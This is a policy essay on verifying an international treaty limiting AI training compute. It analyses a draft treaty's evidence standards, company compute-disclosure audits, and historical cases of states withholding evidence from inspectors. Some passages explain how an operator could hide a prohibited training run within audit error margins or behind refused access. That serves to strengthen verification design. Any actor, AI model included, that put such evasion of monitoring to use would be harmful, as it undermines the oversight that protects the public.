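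The clause exists because today's chips have weak security. Scher and colleagues expect that owners could bypass remote monitoring, so they want either continuous on-site checks or a shutdown until better tools exist. They cite an estimate that developing suitable mechanisms in the chips would take two to five years. The clause also gives operators a reason to cooperate, because they hold the logs and lose money while the doubt lasts.

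Researchers disagree about how many data centers could meet the test at first. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, likewise expects in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down until better tools allowed them to reopen. Scher and colleagues think that data centers could keep running existing models for users under supervision, for example on chips with connections too slow for large-scale training. If Scher and colleagues are wrong, a clause meant for doubtful cases would apply to nearly every large data center on the first day.

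Article VII allows foreign inspectors' access to be more limited at sensitive facilities, such as military and intelligence sites, but it doesn't lower the assurance that those facilities must provide. The technical body would have to reach the same confidence with less evidence, accept more doubt about the sites best placed to hide a prohibited training run, or order a military data center to shut down.

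### One word for an inspection and an attack

Four decisions in the draft depend on what counts as "credible": whether to protect a whistleblower, whether to inspect a suspected site, whether to use force to stop a project, and whether to use force against a state that has left the agreement. The draft never defines the word. Bracketed notes mark many details left for later annexes, such as the exact definition of an AI chip, but not the meaning of "credible".

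Credible evidence usually means evidence that a reasonable person could believe, which is close to the "reasonable grounds" standard. But both sides can have credible evidence. For example, an engineer might give a plausible report that the borrowed chips were training a model, while the physics group produces plausible simulation results. This conflict is a good reason to send inspectors to find out which account is true, but a poor reason to destroy the chips.

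Article XII also requires protective actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. These conditions limit what a state may do once it believes the accusation, but they don't specify how sure it must be. The state must also publish its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and the conditions under which it will stop, but it doesn't have to publish its evidence.

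A defender of the draft could reply that the standard of proof for using force should be low. Scher and colleagues compare the danger from a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, and if a missed violation is that harmful, the cost formula supports acting on a small probability. They also argue that stating the right to use force explicitly makes deterrence clearer and allows the treaty to restrict its misuse. But the presumption in Article II also extends this right to force against a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, and an attack by one nuclear power on another could also be catastrophic.

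MIRI argues that an alarming crisis or near miss could quickly create the political will that critics of the proposal often say governments lack. Negotiators would have little time to argue over a definition after a crisis, which is a reason to write separate standards for inspection and force into the draft now.

### Thirty-six hours, five days

Any party can raise a concern under Article XI. The questioned state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar request. Scher and colleagues halved this because digital developments spread fast, and they suspect even five days is too long. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a prohibited run before the acknowledgment is due.

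The deadlines are meant to be short enough that states will wait for a ruling before they take protective action. They place only a light burden of production on the questioned state, because Article XI doesn't specify what a clarification must contain and attaches no automatic consequence to a late or empty one. The accuser can only take the matter to the council, which may ask the technical body for more documents or consider a challenge inspection. In the physics group's case, a better clause would require the job records, the code and a sample of the output within the five days.

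If the council approves an inspection, the host state must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch it and search anyone who leaves. The host state has a say in choosing the inspectors. It also need not accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit, which is too few to follow up every statistical anomaly. With daily chip-hour accounts and an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, 500 data centers would produce about 240 false alarms a year. If every false alarm led to a challenge inspection, a state with a fifth of those data centers would reach its limit in about five months, so inspectors already on site would have to deal with most anomalies.

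### Two members, each with a veto

The draft requires consensus for both challenge inspections and findings of a violation, and it does not exclude the accused state from the decision. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of a data center on their own territory, but a smaller state could not. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, a challenge inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council votes to stop it.

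Excluding the accused would not work while the council has only two members, because the accuser would then be the sole judge. Adding members would not help either if the council kept deciding by consensus, since each new member would bring another veto. The parties would have to let a majority or an independent panel decide the facts.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the two members disagree. Disagreement prevents a training run under Article IV, because inspectors from both countries must approve it, but prevents an inspection under Article X. Under the shutdown clause, chips go off when the technical body decides that assurance is lacking, so a state that sits on the council can keep its own chips on by vetoing that decision. The clause would work like Article IV if it kept chips off until the technical body certified them, because a veto would then leave them off.

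Scher and colleagues accept the vetoes because they think no agreement can work without both countries, and they don't expect either country to rely on a joint verdict. The technical body must pass everything it receives to both governments, and each government also runs its own verification, drawing on its intelligence services. Article XII allows a state to act without a vote, so a founding member could attack the other's data center even though it would need the other's consent to inspect it. The council would review the attack afterward, again by consensus, so the attacker could block a finding that it had acted wrongly.

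### How other proposals treat proof

Harack and colleagues, who analyze several families of agreements, treat the certainty a Verifier needs as a political choice. They also list the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims as a difficulty of verification. Under a training limit, one authentic record can prove that a forbidden run took place, but proving that none did takes more than a single record. A rule that leaves chips on until someone proves a violation is therefore much easier for an operator to satisfy than one that keeps them off until someone proves compliance.

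They also consider outside observation to be of limited use for checking computations. It can show broadly what a state is doing, such as investing in chips and power supply, but it can't reliably show what the chips compute. This is a problem for Article XII of the MIRI draft, because a state acting on its own evidence may know that a data center exists without knowing whether anyone has trained a model there.

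AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040. The two countries install monitoring devices in each other's facilities and keep their newest computers where the other side can destroy them, so a government that broke the deal could lose the machines it needed to benefit from cheating. This makes a joint verdict less important, but each government would still need a standard of proof. It would have to decide how certain it must be of a violation before destroying the other's computers, and a mistake would end a deal that both sides were keeping.

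*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, examines how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that a monitor can check. It discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. "Proof" here means a way of verifying a claim, and the abstract gives no standard of proof or rule on who bears the burden. The paper's emphasis on checkable claims still exposes a weakness in Article XII. Inspectors could test the claim that a cluster ran no training above 10²⁴ FLOP last month, but they have no comparable test for whether work was "aimed at" superintelligence.

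### Company disclosures and a 6 percent error

A November 2026 proposal starts with companies instead of states. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that AI companies should regularly report how they use their computing capacity, and that outside auditors should verify the reports. The auditors would have to check that the capacity they can see is used as reported, and that the company has no hidden capacity.

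*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could track and report how much of its compute goes to capabilities work. The company would log the chip-hours each job used, along with details such as the type of chip, who ran the job and when. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and datasets. AI systems and human reviewers would then classify each job, counting it as capabilities work if it had any positive effect on AI capabilities. The company would convert the different chips to a common unit, estimate how much capacity was idle, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks.

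Each report would also include an estimated error rate and the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Readers could then see what remained in doubt, rather than learning only that the company passed its audit. However, the reporting rules attach no particular consequence to an unresolved discrepancy. A regulator or treaty body would have to add one.

The report would describe a random sample of projects that the company had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 10 percent of the computing in that category had the wrong label, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If only 1 percent did, the chance would be 26 percent. Someone would still have to recognize the mistake from the project's description.

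With additional auditing measures, Dean and Larsen think companies could keep the error to about 6 percent, even under significant pressure to cheat. Their summary of these measures does not specify what the 6 percent is a percentage of, which greatly affects what a company's report can prove. In a blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider limiting capabilities work to 15 percent of a company's computing. If the error can be as large as 6 percentage points of all computing, a company that reports 12 percent could be using anywhere from 6 to 18 percent. Only a report of 9 percent or less would prove compliance, and only one above 21 percent would prove a breach. If the error is 6 percent of the reported figure, only reports between roughly 14 and 16 percent would prove neither.

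Either version would be accurate enough to show a large change. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company reduces capabilities work from about two-thirds of its computing to 20 percent, a difference far larger than the error. A ban on individual training runs is much harder to enforce with these reports. Over two weeks, 6 percent of the capacity of 100,000 H100s is about 2 million chip-hours, enough for seven runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. On 10,000 H100s it is about 200,000 chip-hours, so a prohibited run could fit within the combined error of two consecutive reports. To settle a case like this, auditors would have to examine the individual jobs behind the totals.

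To discourage false reporting, Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their reports through a channel that carries penalties. They would start with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing that law to affect AI governance well beyond the state. Dean and Larsen would then move the reports into financial disclosures or a regulation with stronger penalties. They hope the prospect of liability would lead chief executives and boards to check the figures themselves, but accept that executives could still lie or be unaware of a conspiracy among their staff.

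If misreporting carries liability, a prosecutor could win by showing that a report was false, without proving that the hidden work was a forbidden training run. The 6 percent error would protect a company whose figures were slightly wrong, but not one whose own log contradicted its report.

Larsen and Dean published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. They also designed their system for companies, and a rival government might not trust an auditor or a court in the company's own country. But the logs would be useful under a treaty whoever audited them. If the data center's operator had recorded the physics group's name, code and hours at the time, it could answer a question about the power readings well within five days. Inspectors could then compare the answer with a record the operator made before anyone asked.

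## Refused access, withheld documents and destroyed records

An operator can refuse to hand over its logs, or delete them if it fears what they would show. The monitoring body might then draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal or deletion as a sign that the evidence would have hurt the operator. This inference is sound in Hay and Spier's hypothetical case, where the evidence is an undisputed videotape. It fails if the tape also shows a military secret, which gives the operator another reason to withhold it, or if nobody made a tape.

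The strength of a refusal as evidence is a likelihood ratio:

chance that a violator would refuse / chance that a compliant state would refuse.

Violators nearly always have a reason to refuse access, so the strength of a refusal as evidence depends mainly on how often compliant states refuse. If every violator refuses, a refusal doubles the odds of a violation when half of compliant states also refuse, and multiplies them by 100 when one compliant state in 100 does.

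### What courts have made of silence

In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but argued that nobody could have done so without Albania's knowledge. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that the presence of the mines neither made Albania responsible nor shifted the burden of proof. But because a state has exclusive control of its territory, its victim often cannot get direct proof, and so must be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", in the words of the court's summary.

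The court then relied on Albania's close watch over the channel and on naval experts who thought that lookouts on the coast would have noticed anyone laying mines. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. Britain was allowed to rely on indirect evidence, but that evidence had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Under a training limit, an accuser could make the same argument for relying on chip purchases and power readings, since the data center is on the accused state's territory.

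That argument rests on who controls the territory and doesn't require the accused to have refused anything. In the same case, the judges asked Britain for a set of naval orders, and Britain withheld them as secret. The court said it could conclude no more from the refusal than the ships' actions already showed.

A more damaging refusal occurred in Bosnia's case against Serbia, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2007. The court required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia was responsible for genocide. Some of the most promising evidence was in the minutes of the Supreme Defense Council, which directed the Yugoslav army. Belgrade had given the minutes to the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but the International Court had only redacted copies. A press report reposted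 in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa* quotes lawyers who said that Belgrade cited national security but was also open about wanting to protect its position in the genocide case.

Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to order the release of the full minutes. Its lawyer, Sakib Softić, explains in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* that the court refused because it thought it already had enough evidence. The court then found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but had neither committed it nor been complicit. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, argued in a dissent published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 2007) that the court should have demanded the unedited minutes and, if Serbia refused, drawn inferences more freely.

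His objection is persuasive on procedure. The court asked Bosnia for near-certainty, did not order the documents that might have supplied it, and drew no inference against Serbia, which had them. What the judges should have inferred is less clear. To attribute the massacre to Serbia, they required proof that Serbia had directed or controlled the operation, and the missing passages might instead have recorded pay and supplies for the Bosnian Serb army. A court can reasonably infer a fact from a missing document only if the document would probably have contained that fact.

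In a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute over aircraft subsidies, Brazil accused Canada of supporting its aircraft makers through cheap loans from a state lender, the Export Development Corporation. A WTO panel asked Canada for details of the lending, and Canada refused. The panel drew no inference from the refusal and ruled that Brazil had not made its initial case. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body held that Canada had been obliged to answer and that panels may draw inferences from a refusal. It suggested that it might have drawn one itself. But the choice belonged to the panel, and *Dispute Settlement*, a Canadian government account, explains that the panel made no legal error by declining to draw an inference.

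Serbia and Canada each withheld evidence, and neither lost the disputed point as a result. A party that expects similar discretion over how refusals are treated has good reason to risk withholding evidence, so a training treaty would need to specify in advance which refusals have consequences and what those consequences are.

### Iraq's missing weapons

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq declared part of its stock, but that summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest and many of the records. When it admitted this in March 1992, it could not document what it had destroyed.

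Inspectors could reconstruct some of the history of Iraq's weapons from outside records and physical remains. They accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had bought, because they knew how many the Soviet Union had delivered. Weapons Iraq had made itself were much harder to count.

In one instance, the inspectors drew an adverse inference that proved correct. Iraq denied having had an offensive biological weapons program, but it had bought tens of tons of growth medium, a nutrient for culturing bacteria, from foreign suppliers. This was far more than its hospitals needed, and Iraq could not account for much of it. In April 1995 the inspectors reported a high risk that Iraq had used the medium to make biological weapons. Iraq admitted in July that it had produced biological warfare agents. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, defected, and Iraq then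 admitted that it had put the agents into weapons.

The later inference that Iraq still had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons was wrong. By 2002 the inspectors' unresolved items included an Iraqi air force document suggesting that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Those bombs would have held about 1,000 tons of chemical agent. Iraq also had no convincing proof that it had destroyed the 8,500 liters of anthrax it admitted making, and inspectors thought it could have made more. UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and account fully for its weapons programs. Iraq responded with a declaration of about 12,000 pages that resolved few of these questions.

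Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Security Council in February 2003 that it must not jump to the conclusion that Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons existed, though they might. If they did not, he wanted Iraq to provide credible evidence of that. The United States and its allies invaded the next month, relying partly on intelligence that proved wrong. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported that it had found a small number of old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and it found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making them.

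Suppliers had records of selling Iraq the growth medium, and a peaceful Iraq would have had little use for so much, so the purchases were evidence of a weapons programme. The poor accounts of 2002 showed only that records were missing. Because Iraq had destroyed those records, it would have had trouble proving its case whether or not it had kept any weapons. The gaps were therefore weak evidence that it had kept them, with a likelihood ratio not far above one.

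It was reasonable to require Iraq to prove its disarmament, since Iraq had started the war, hidden whole programs and held whatever records survived. Iraq failed to meet that burden of proof, and the Security Council could justifiably keep inspectors in the country. But it was a mistake to treat this failure as proof of a stockpile. Inspectors could also still check Iraq's claims of destruction. In early 2003 Iraq dug up a site where it said it had destroyed 157 bombs built for biological agents, and inspectors identified the remains of well over 100.

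### Dair Alzour

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria in September 2007. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), Syria removed much of the equipment within seven weeks, demolished what was left and buried it. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, after a tip that the building had been a nuclear reactor. Syria told them the building had been a military installation connected with missiles.

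For the next three years, the agency asked for building documents, access to the debris, and visits to three other locations that the tip had linked to the site. Syria replied that it had no duty to provide more because the sites were military and not nuclear. The agency answered that its agreement with Syria contained no exception for military sites. It also repeatedly offered to arrange the checks to protect military secrets.

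The agency had enough other evidence to reach a conclusion. Satellite images showed a building of the right size and shape for a North Korean type of reactor, and images taken just after the bombing showed what looked like reactor shielding and a spent-fuel pond. The soil contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said they came from the Israeli missiles, but their shape and distribution made that unlikely.

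Syria's most revealing claim was that the pumps on the river fed a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometers away. Images from before the bombing showed no connection to that plant, but showed pipes that could carry river water to the building and back, with enough capacity to cool a 25-megawatt reactor. After the bombing, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and laid a new one to the treatment plant. A compliant state might well refuse to discuss a missile site, but it would have much less reason to change the pipes to match its account.

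In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It explained in a footnote that absolute proof is impossible under safeguards and that it has to draw reasonable inferences from all the available information. The Board of Governors found Syria in breach the next month. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, said that Syria had had ample time to cooperate but that his inspectors had enough information to reach a conclusion without its help.

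The same report treats another Syrian discrepancy differently. Inspectors had found undeclared types of uranium particles at a small research reactor, and sampling did not support Syria's first two explanations. The agency did not presume something worse because of those failures. Syria then said that staff had done unreported experiments, and it let inspectors take samples at the plant where the uranium had supposedly originated. The results were compatible with this third explanation, and the agency returned the matter to routine monitoring.

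After Bashar al-Assad's fall in December 2024, inspectors could check the 2011 conclusion. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that samples taken in 2024 at one of the three other locations contained processed natural uranium. Syria's new authorities had no information that could explain it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel*. In July 2026, the authorities told the agency about another site. Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* that Grossi, the agency's current head, described inspectors tearing down walls to reach what was hidden there. The inspectors found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal. According to Murphy (2026) in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 55 tons had already been made into fuel rods.

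Excavation at Dair Alzour also exposed cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The fuel rods are especially strong evidence because a missile site would have no use for them. The agency nevertheless kept the words "very likely", according to Murphy's *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026), and on September 9, 2026 the Board ended its finding of non-compliance, though some questions are still open. According to Farrey's *Syria* (2026), Britain's representative asked for further reports on where the material came from. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) quotes a nuclear research institute that still wants to know about North Korea's part in the project.

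The new findings also show what the agency missed by being cautious. In 2011 it declined to assess what the three related locations were for because it had no access to them and little independent evidence about them. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reported that the agency now connects one with uranium conversion or fuel production and another with planned reprocessing. Inferring a violation from refused access alone would have been right about these locations but wrong about Iraq in 2003, and in 2011 the agency could not tell which case it faced.

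### Why an innocent state refuses

Military secrecy is the most common reason states give for refusing inspectors, and it is often true. A compliant state may run weapons simulations on the same cluster that inspectors want to examine, and the details could help an enemy. Because the reason is plausible, a state with a prohibited model on that cluster can also use it.

A state may also want others to think it is more dangerous than it is. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a weaker state that can refuse inspections to keep a stronger one unsure whether it is armed. The doubt can deter an attack, so it partly replaces weapons, and some unarmed states refuse inspections along with the armed ones. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam Hussein wanted sanctions lifted, which required openness, but also wanted Iran to believe that Iraq might still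 have chemical weapons. A government that has fallen behind in AI could see the same advantage in letting rivals suspect that it has a secret model.

Fear can keep people silent even when their government would gain from the truth. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraqi scientists had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and were afraid he would find out, so they could not tell inspectors truthfully where it had gone. An engineer who accidentally lost a month of training logs might hide the loss for similar reasons.

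States also refuse access out of pride or as a bargaining tactic. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's surveillance cameras after the agency's Board of Governors criticized the country. Because the removal was a public protest, it is weaker evidence of a particular hidden activity than a camera that quietly fails. The agency still could no longer monitor what Iran did at those sites.

Finally, the records may never have existed, or may have been lost through no fault of the present government. Syria's new authorities could not explain the uranium particles because the people who knew about them had worked for Assad. Someone else may also have destroyed the evidence, as when Israel bombed the building in Syria before inspectors had seen it, which the IAEA said it regretted. Only the clearing of the rubble can count against Syria in that case. Murphy reported in September 2026 that inspectors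 had still not returned to the Iranian sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, and that the agency no longer knew what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. Iran's refusal of access since the bombing can count against it, unlike the bomb damage itself.

### When the inference is fair

Each of these reasons raises the share of compliant states that would refuse, which weakens the inference. A treaty can lower that share by how it frames its duties and requests, and four conditions account for most of the reduction.

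Missing evidence should count against a state only if the state had a clear duty to keep it before it disappeared. If a treaty requires operators to keep job logs for two years, a compliant operator will nearly always have last month's log. If an operator deleted a log before the treaty took effect, the deletion proves little.

The request must also be specific. Many compliant states would refuse a request for "everything about your AI program", but far fewer would refuse one for the job log of one group of chips for three named days. If a state did refuse the narrower request, inspectors would know what information was missing.

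The inspectors must have offered a less intrusive way to answer the same question. Suppose that 90 percent of violators refuse whatever inspectors propose. Suppose also that 60 percent of compliant states refuse to open a military site, but only 5 percent refuse a rerun in a sealed room that reveals only a match. Refusing to open the site then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, while refusing both the site visit and the rerun has a ratio of at least 18. The IAEA's offer to protect Syria's secrets worked this way because it removed the best innocent reason for refusing.

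The last condition is that no plausible innocent reason remains. The state should bear the burden of production, since it knows why it refused. It should have to support a claim of "national security" or "a technical fault" with evidence, such as a repair record or a damaged drive. That evidence should be enough unless inspectors can show that it is false.

These conditions determine whether a refusal is suspicious, but inspectors still need evidence like the growth medium or the cooling pipes to connect it to a prohibited act.

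### Logs, military clusters and sensors

The data center that lent chips to the physics group illustrates the difference. After the power alarm, the probability of a violation was about 9 percent. The table shows how much various refusals would raise that probability. The percentages of operators who would refuse are invented, since nobody has measured them.

| What the operator does | Violators who would do it | Compliant operators who would | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a violation afterward |
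|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the logs after a specific request | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 98% |
| Deleted the logs earlier, on a schedule the treaty allowed | 50% | 50% | 1 | 9% |
| Refuses full inspection of a military cluster | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 11% |
| Also refuses a sealed-room check there | 90% | 10% | 9 | 47% |
| Disables a sensor for three hours without warning | 30% | 3% | 10 | 50% |

How strongly deleting logs after a request suggests a violation depends almost entirely on how rarely honest operators do the same. If carelessness or a badly configured cleanup program leads 2 percent of them to do it, the probability of a violation falls from 98 to about 71 percent. In American federal courts, under a rule revised in 2015, a judge may presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A treaty body could assess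 intent by looking at who gave the command to delete the logs, when they gave it, and whether the backups disappeared too. Requiring operators to keep a second copy at another site would make innocent losses much rarer.

A refusal at the military cluster is weak evidence until the body has offered the sealed-room check. Even then, the table's likelihood ratios for the two refusals there are probably too high for this case. Among compliant operators that set off a power alarm, an unusually large share will be doing secret work, and those operators are the most likely to refuse. The alarm and the refusal would then have the same innocent cause, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence of training. The body should treat the refusal as a reason to restrict the cluster, not as proof of training.

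A disabled sensor is easier to handle because inspectors can add up the missing chip-hours, as they can with missing attestations. Three hours on 10,000 H100s provide about 11 percent of the computation for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so hiding a whole prohibited run would take ten such gaps. Inspectors could also compare the gap with readings from a second sensor on a separate power supply. If the treaty required operators to pause the chips whenever a sensor stopped reporting, inspectors would have little need to infer anything from the gap, and operators would have a reason to repair the sensor quickly.

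### A broken duty and a forbidden run

Failing to provide evidence can be a breach in itself, whatever the evidence would have shown. To prove that breach, the monitoring body need only show that the operator had to keep a log, that inspectors asked for it and that the operator did not produce it. This is far easier than proving what ten thousand chips computed. The IAEA's Board found in 2025 that Iran's failure to cooperate was non-compliance, and in September 2026 it referred Iran to the Security Council on that ground. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) reported that 23 of the Board's 35 members voted in favor.

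A separate breach deters destruction only if the penalty is high enough. Suppose that a violator's log would convict it with probability q, that a conviction costs L, and that destroying the log costs R because inspectors always notice. The violator does better to destroy the log whenever

R < q × L.

If the log would lead to a conviction half the time, the penalty for destroying it has to be at least half the penalty for the forbidden run. If drafters treat record-keeping as paperwork and set only a small fine, violators could destroy the log to avoid the larger penalty. But a penalty large enough to deter this would be unfair to an operator whose storage had failed, which is another reason to distinguish deliberate destruction from accidental loss.

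When records are lost by accident, or nobody can prove intent, the treaty could count every undocumented chip-hour toward the operator's training total. A five-hour gap in the logs of 10,000 H100s would add 50,000 chip-hours to that total, out of the roughly 278,000 that a run at the limit takes. The operator could have these hours removed by showing what the chips had done, for example with a copy of a simulation's output and a successful rerun. This puts the burden of the uncertainty on the operator without requiring anyone to find that it trained a model.

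Without a further safeguard, such a rule would be dangerous in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Enough missing hours would push the total past the limit, which under the draft creates a presumption that the operator was trying to build superintelligence. That presumption can justify the use of force, so a failed storage drive could in principle lead to an air strike without any direct evidence that a model existed. Drafters could prevent this by specifying that hours counted only because a record is missing may justify a pause, an inspection or a lower allowance, but can never trigger the presumption.

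## National intelligence as evidence

When an operator withholds its records, a rival government may already have copies from a hacked network or an informant among the engineers. Governments also have satellites, sensors and intercepted signals, known in arms control treaties as national technical means. Such intelligence may be the only evidence about a site that inspectors have never visited. But the state that holds the intelligence is usually a rival of the accused and often can't show it without exposing how it was obtained.

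Suppose the United States has a copy of a message in which an engineer describes training a model on the chips that the physics group supposedly borrowed. If American diplomats publish the message, the operator can work out who leaked it or which computer the Americans broke into. If they only say that they have it, other governments must take the word of a state that would gain from shutting down a competitor's chips. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that this problem often deters states from revealing violations, and that an international organization can help by analyzing the intelligence in confidence.

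Acton (2014) writes in *International Verification and Intelligence* that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while international inspectors can confirm or disprove an allegation because states regard them as legitimate and let them visit sites.

### North Korea's waste sites

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the same plant. If the declaration was true, the two should have matched, but they didn't. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. In an IAEA briefing (1993), the agency's head, Hans Blix, compared the plutonium and waste to two gloves from different pairs. The analysis could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted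 to grams or kilograms.

This mismatch made the agency much more interested in American satellite images. In September 1992 two of its officials had visited what looked like a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Images taken during the building's construction showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, that seemed designed for nuclear waste. Other images showed workers burying a second site, erasing its road and planting trees on top. The second site's layout resembled that of a waste store near Baghdad that the agency already knew. According to Blix's figures, separating a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste, so the waste is far harder to hide than the plutonium.

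North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on a third party's information. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency replied that it could not ignore the information because its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. This was a strong reply because North Korea had provided the samples voluntarily. A former inspector recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that the North Koreans had not known how much the samples could reveal. The agency had also shown that it would drop a weak lead when its officials visited another suspected site that September and decided that it had nothing to do with nuclear work.

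In February 1993 the agency showed the images and its sample results to its Board of Governors in a closed session. The Board called on North Korea to open the two sites. North Korea had already had several meetings to explain the mismatch, and it refused again. In April the Board found North Korea non-compliant, basing the finding on the refusal of access. The images had justified the request for access, but a government that distrusted American intelligence could vote for the finding without accepting that the images showed buried waste.

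### The 9M729 missile

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Its inspections ended in 2001, so when the United States later began to suspect Russia of a breach, no inspectors could check.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* traces how slowly the United States disclosed its evidence. According to press reports, American officials had concerns as early as 2008. They raised these concerns with Russia in 2013, and the State Department publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014 without describing the missile or citing any evidence. The department later reported that it had given Russia the manufacturers' names and the test coordinates. In late 2017 it published the missile's Russian designation, 9M729.

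A year later, the director of national intelligence explained how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher and then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful by itself, so to prove the breach, the United States had to show that both involved the same missile. The data that could show this would probably also have revealed to Russia how American sensors tracked its tests.

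Coats accused Russia of demanding details only to find out how the United States had detected the violation. That may be true, but an innocent state would also ask for details, so the demand was weak evidence either way. Russia's changing story was stronger evidence. Russia denied that the missile existed until the United States published its designation. That forced Russia to admit that the missile existed and to claim instead that it could not fly 500 kilometers, which others could test.

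In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister, and a general said that every test of a surface-to-surface missile at the site from 2008 to 2014, except tests of intercontinental missiles, had stayed under the limit. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), a post on a website about Russian nuclear forces, argued that the United States now had to say exactly where Russia was wrong. American officials said that a canister on display could not show how far the missile flew. This was correct, but the United States could have refuted the general's claim by publishing the record of one test flight that exceeded the limit.

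America's allies accepted its finding gradually. In December 2017, after a briefing from the US defense secretary, they said only that the missile "raises serious concerns", as RFE/RL reported. In November 2018 the Dutch government told parliament, in *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2018), that it could independently confirm the breach. A week later NATO foreign ministers endorsed the American finding. The Dutch confirmation added the most, because allies who had seen only the American briefing would have shared any error in it. But the Dutch letter does not describe the evidence, so outsiders had to trust the Dutch government as well as the American one.

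The United States left the treaty in August 2019, but physical evidence became public only in 2025. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) examined images of debris marked 9M729 from a Ukrainian village more than 600 kilometers from Russian territory. An outside expert found the parts consistent with the missile, and a military source said the missile had flown over 1,200 kilometers. The debris alone can't establish the distance, since Russia might have launched from outside its territory. Russia could also have modified the missile since 2019. But together with the source's account, the debris strongly supports the American accusation.

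### Aluminum tubes and uranium from Niger

In the Iraqi case, inspectors could test the intelligence, and two of the main nuclear claims failed. The United States argued that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminum tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. Iraq said they were for 81-millimeter rockets. The American claim seemed plausible partly because Iraq had specified the tubes' dimensions more precisely than simple rockets seemed to need.

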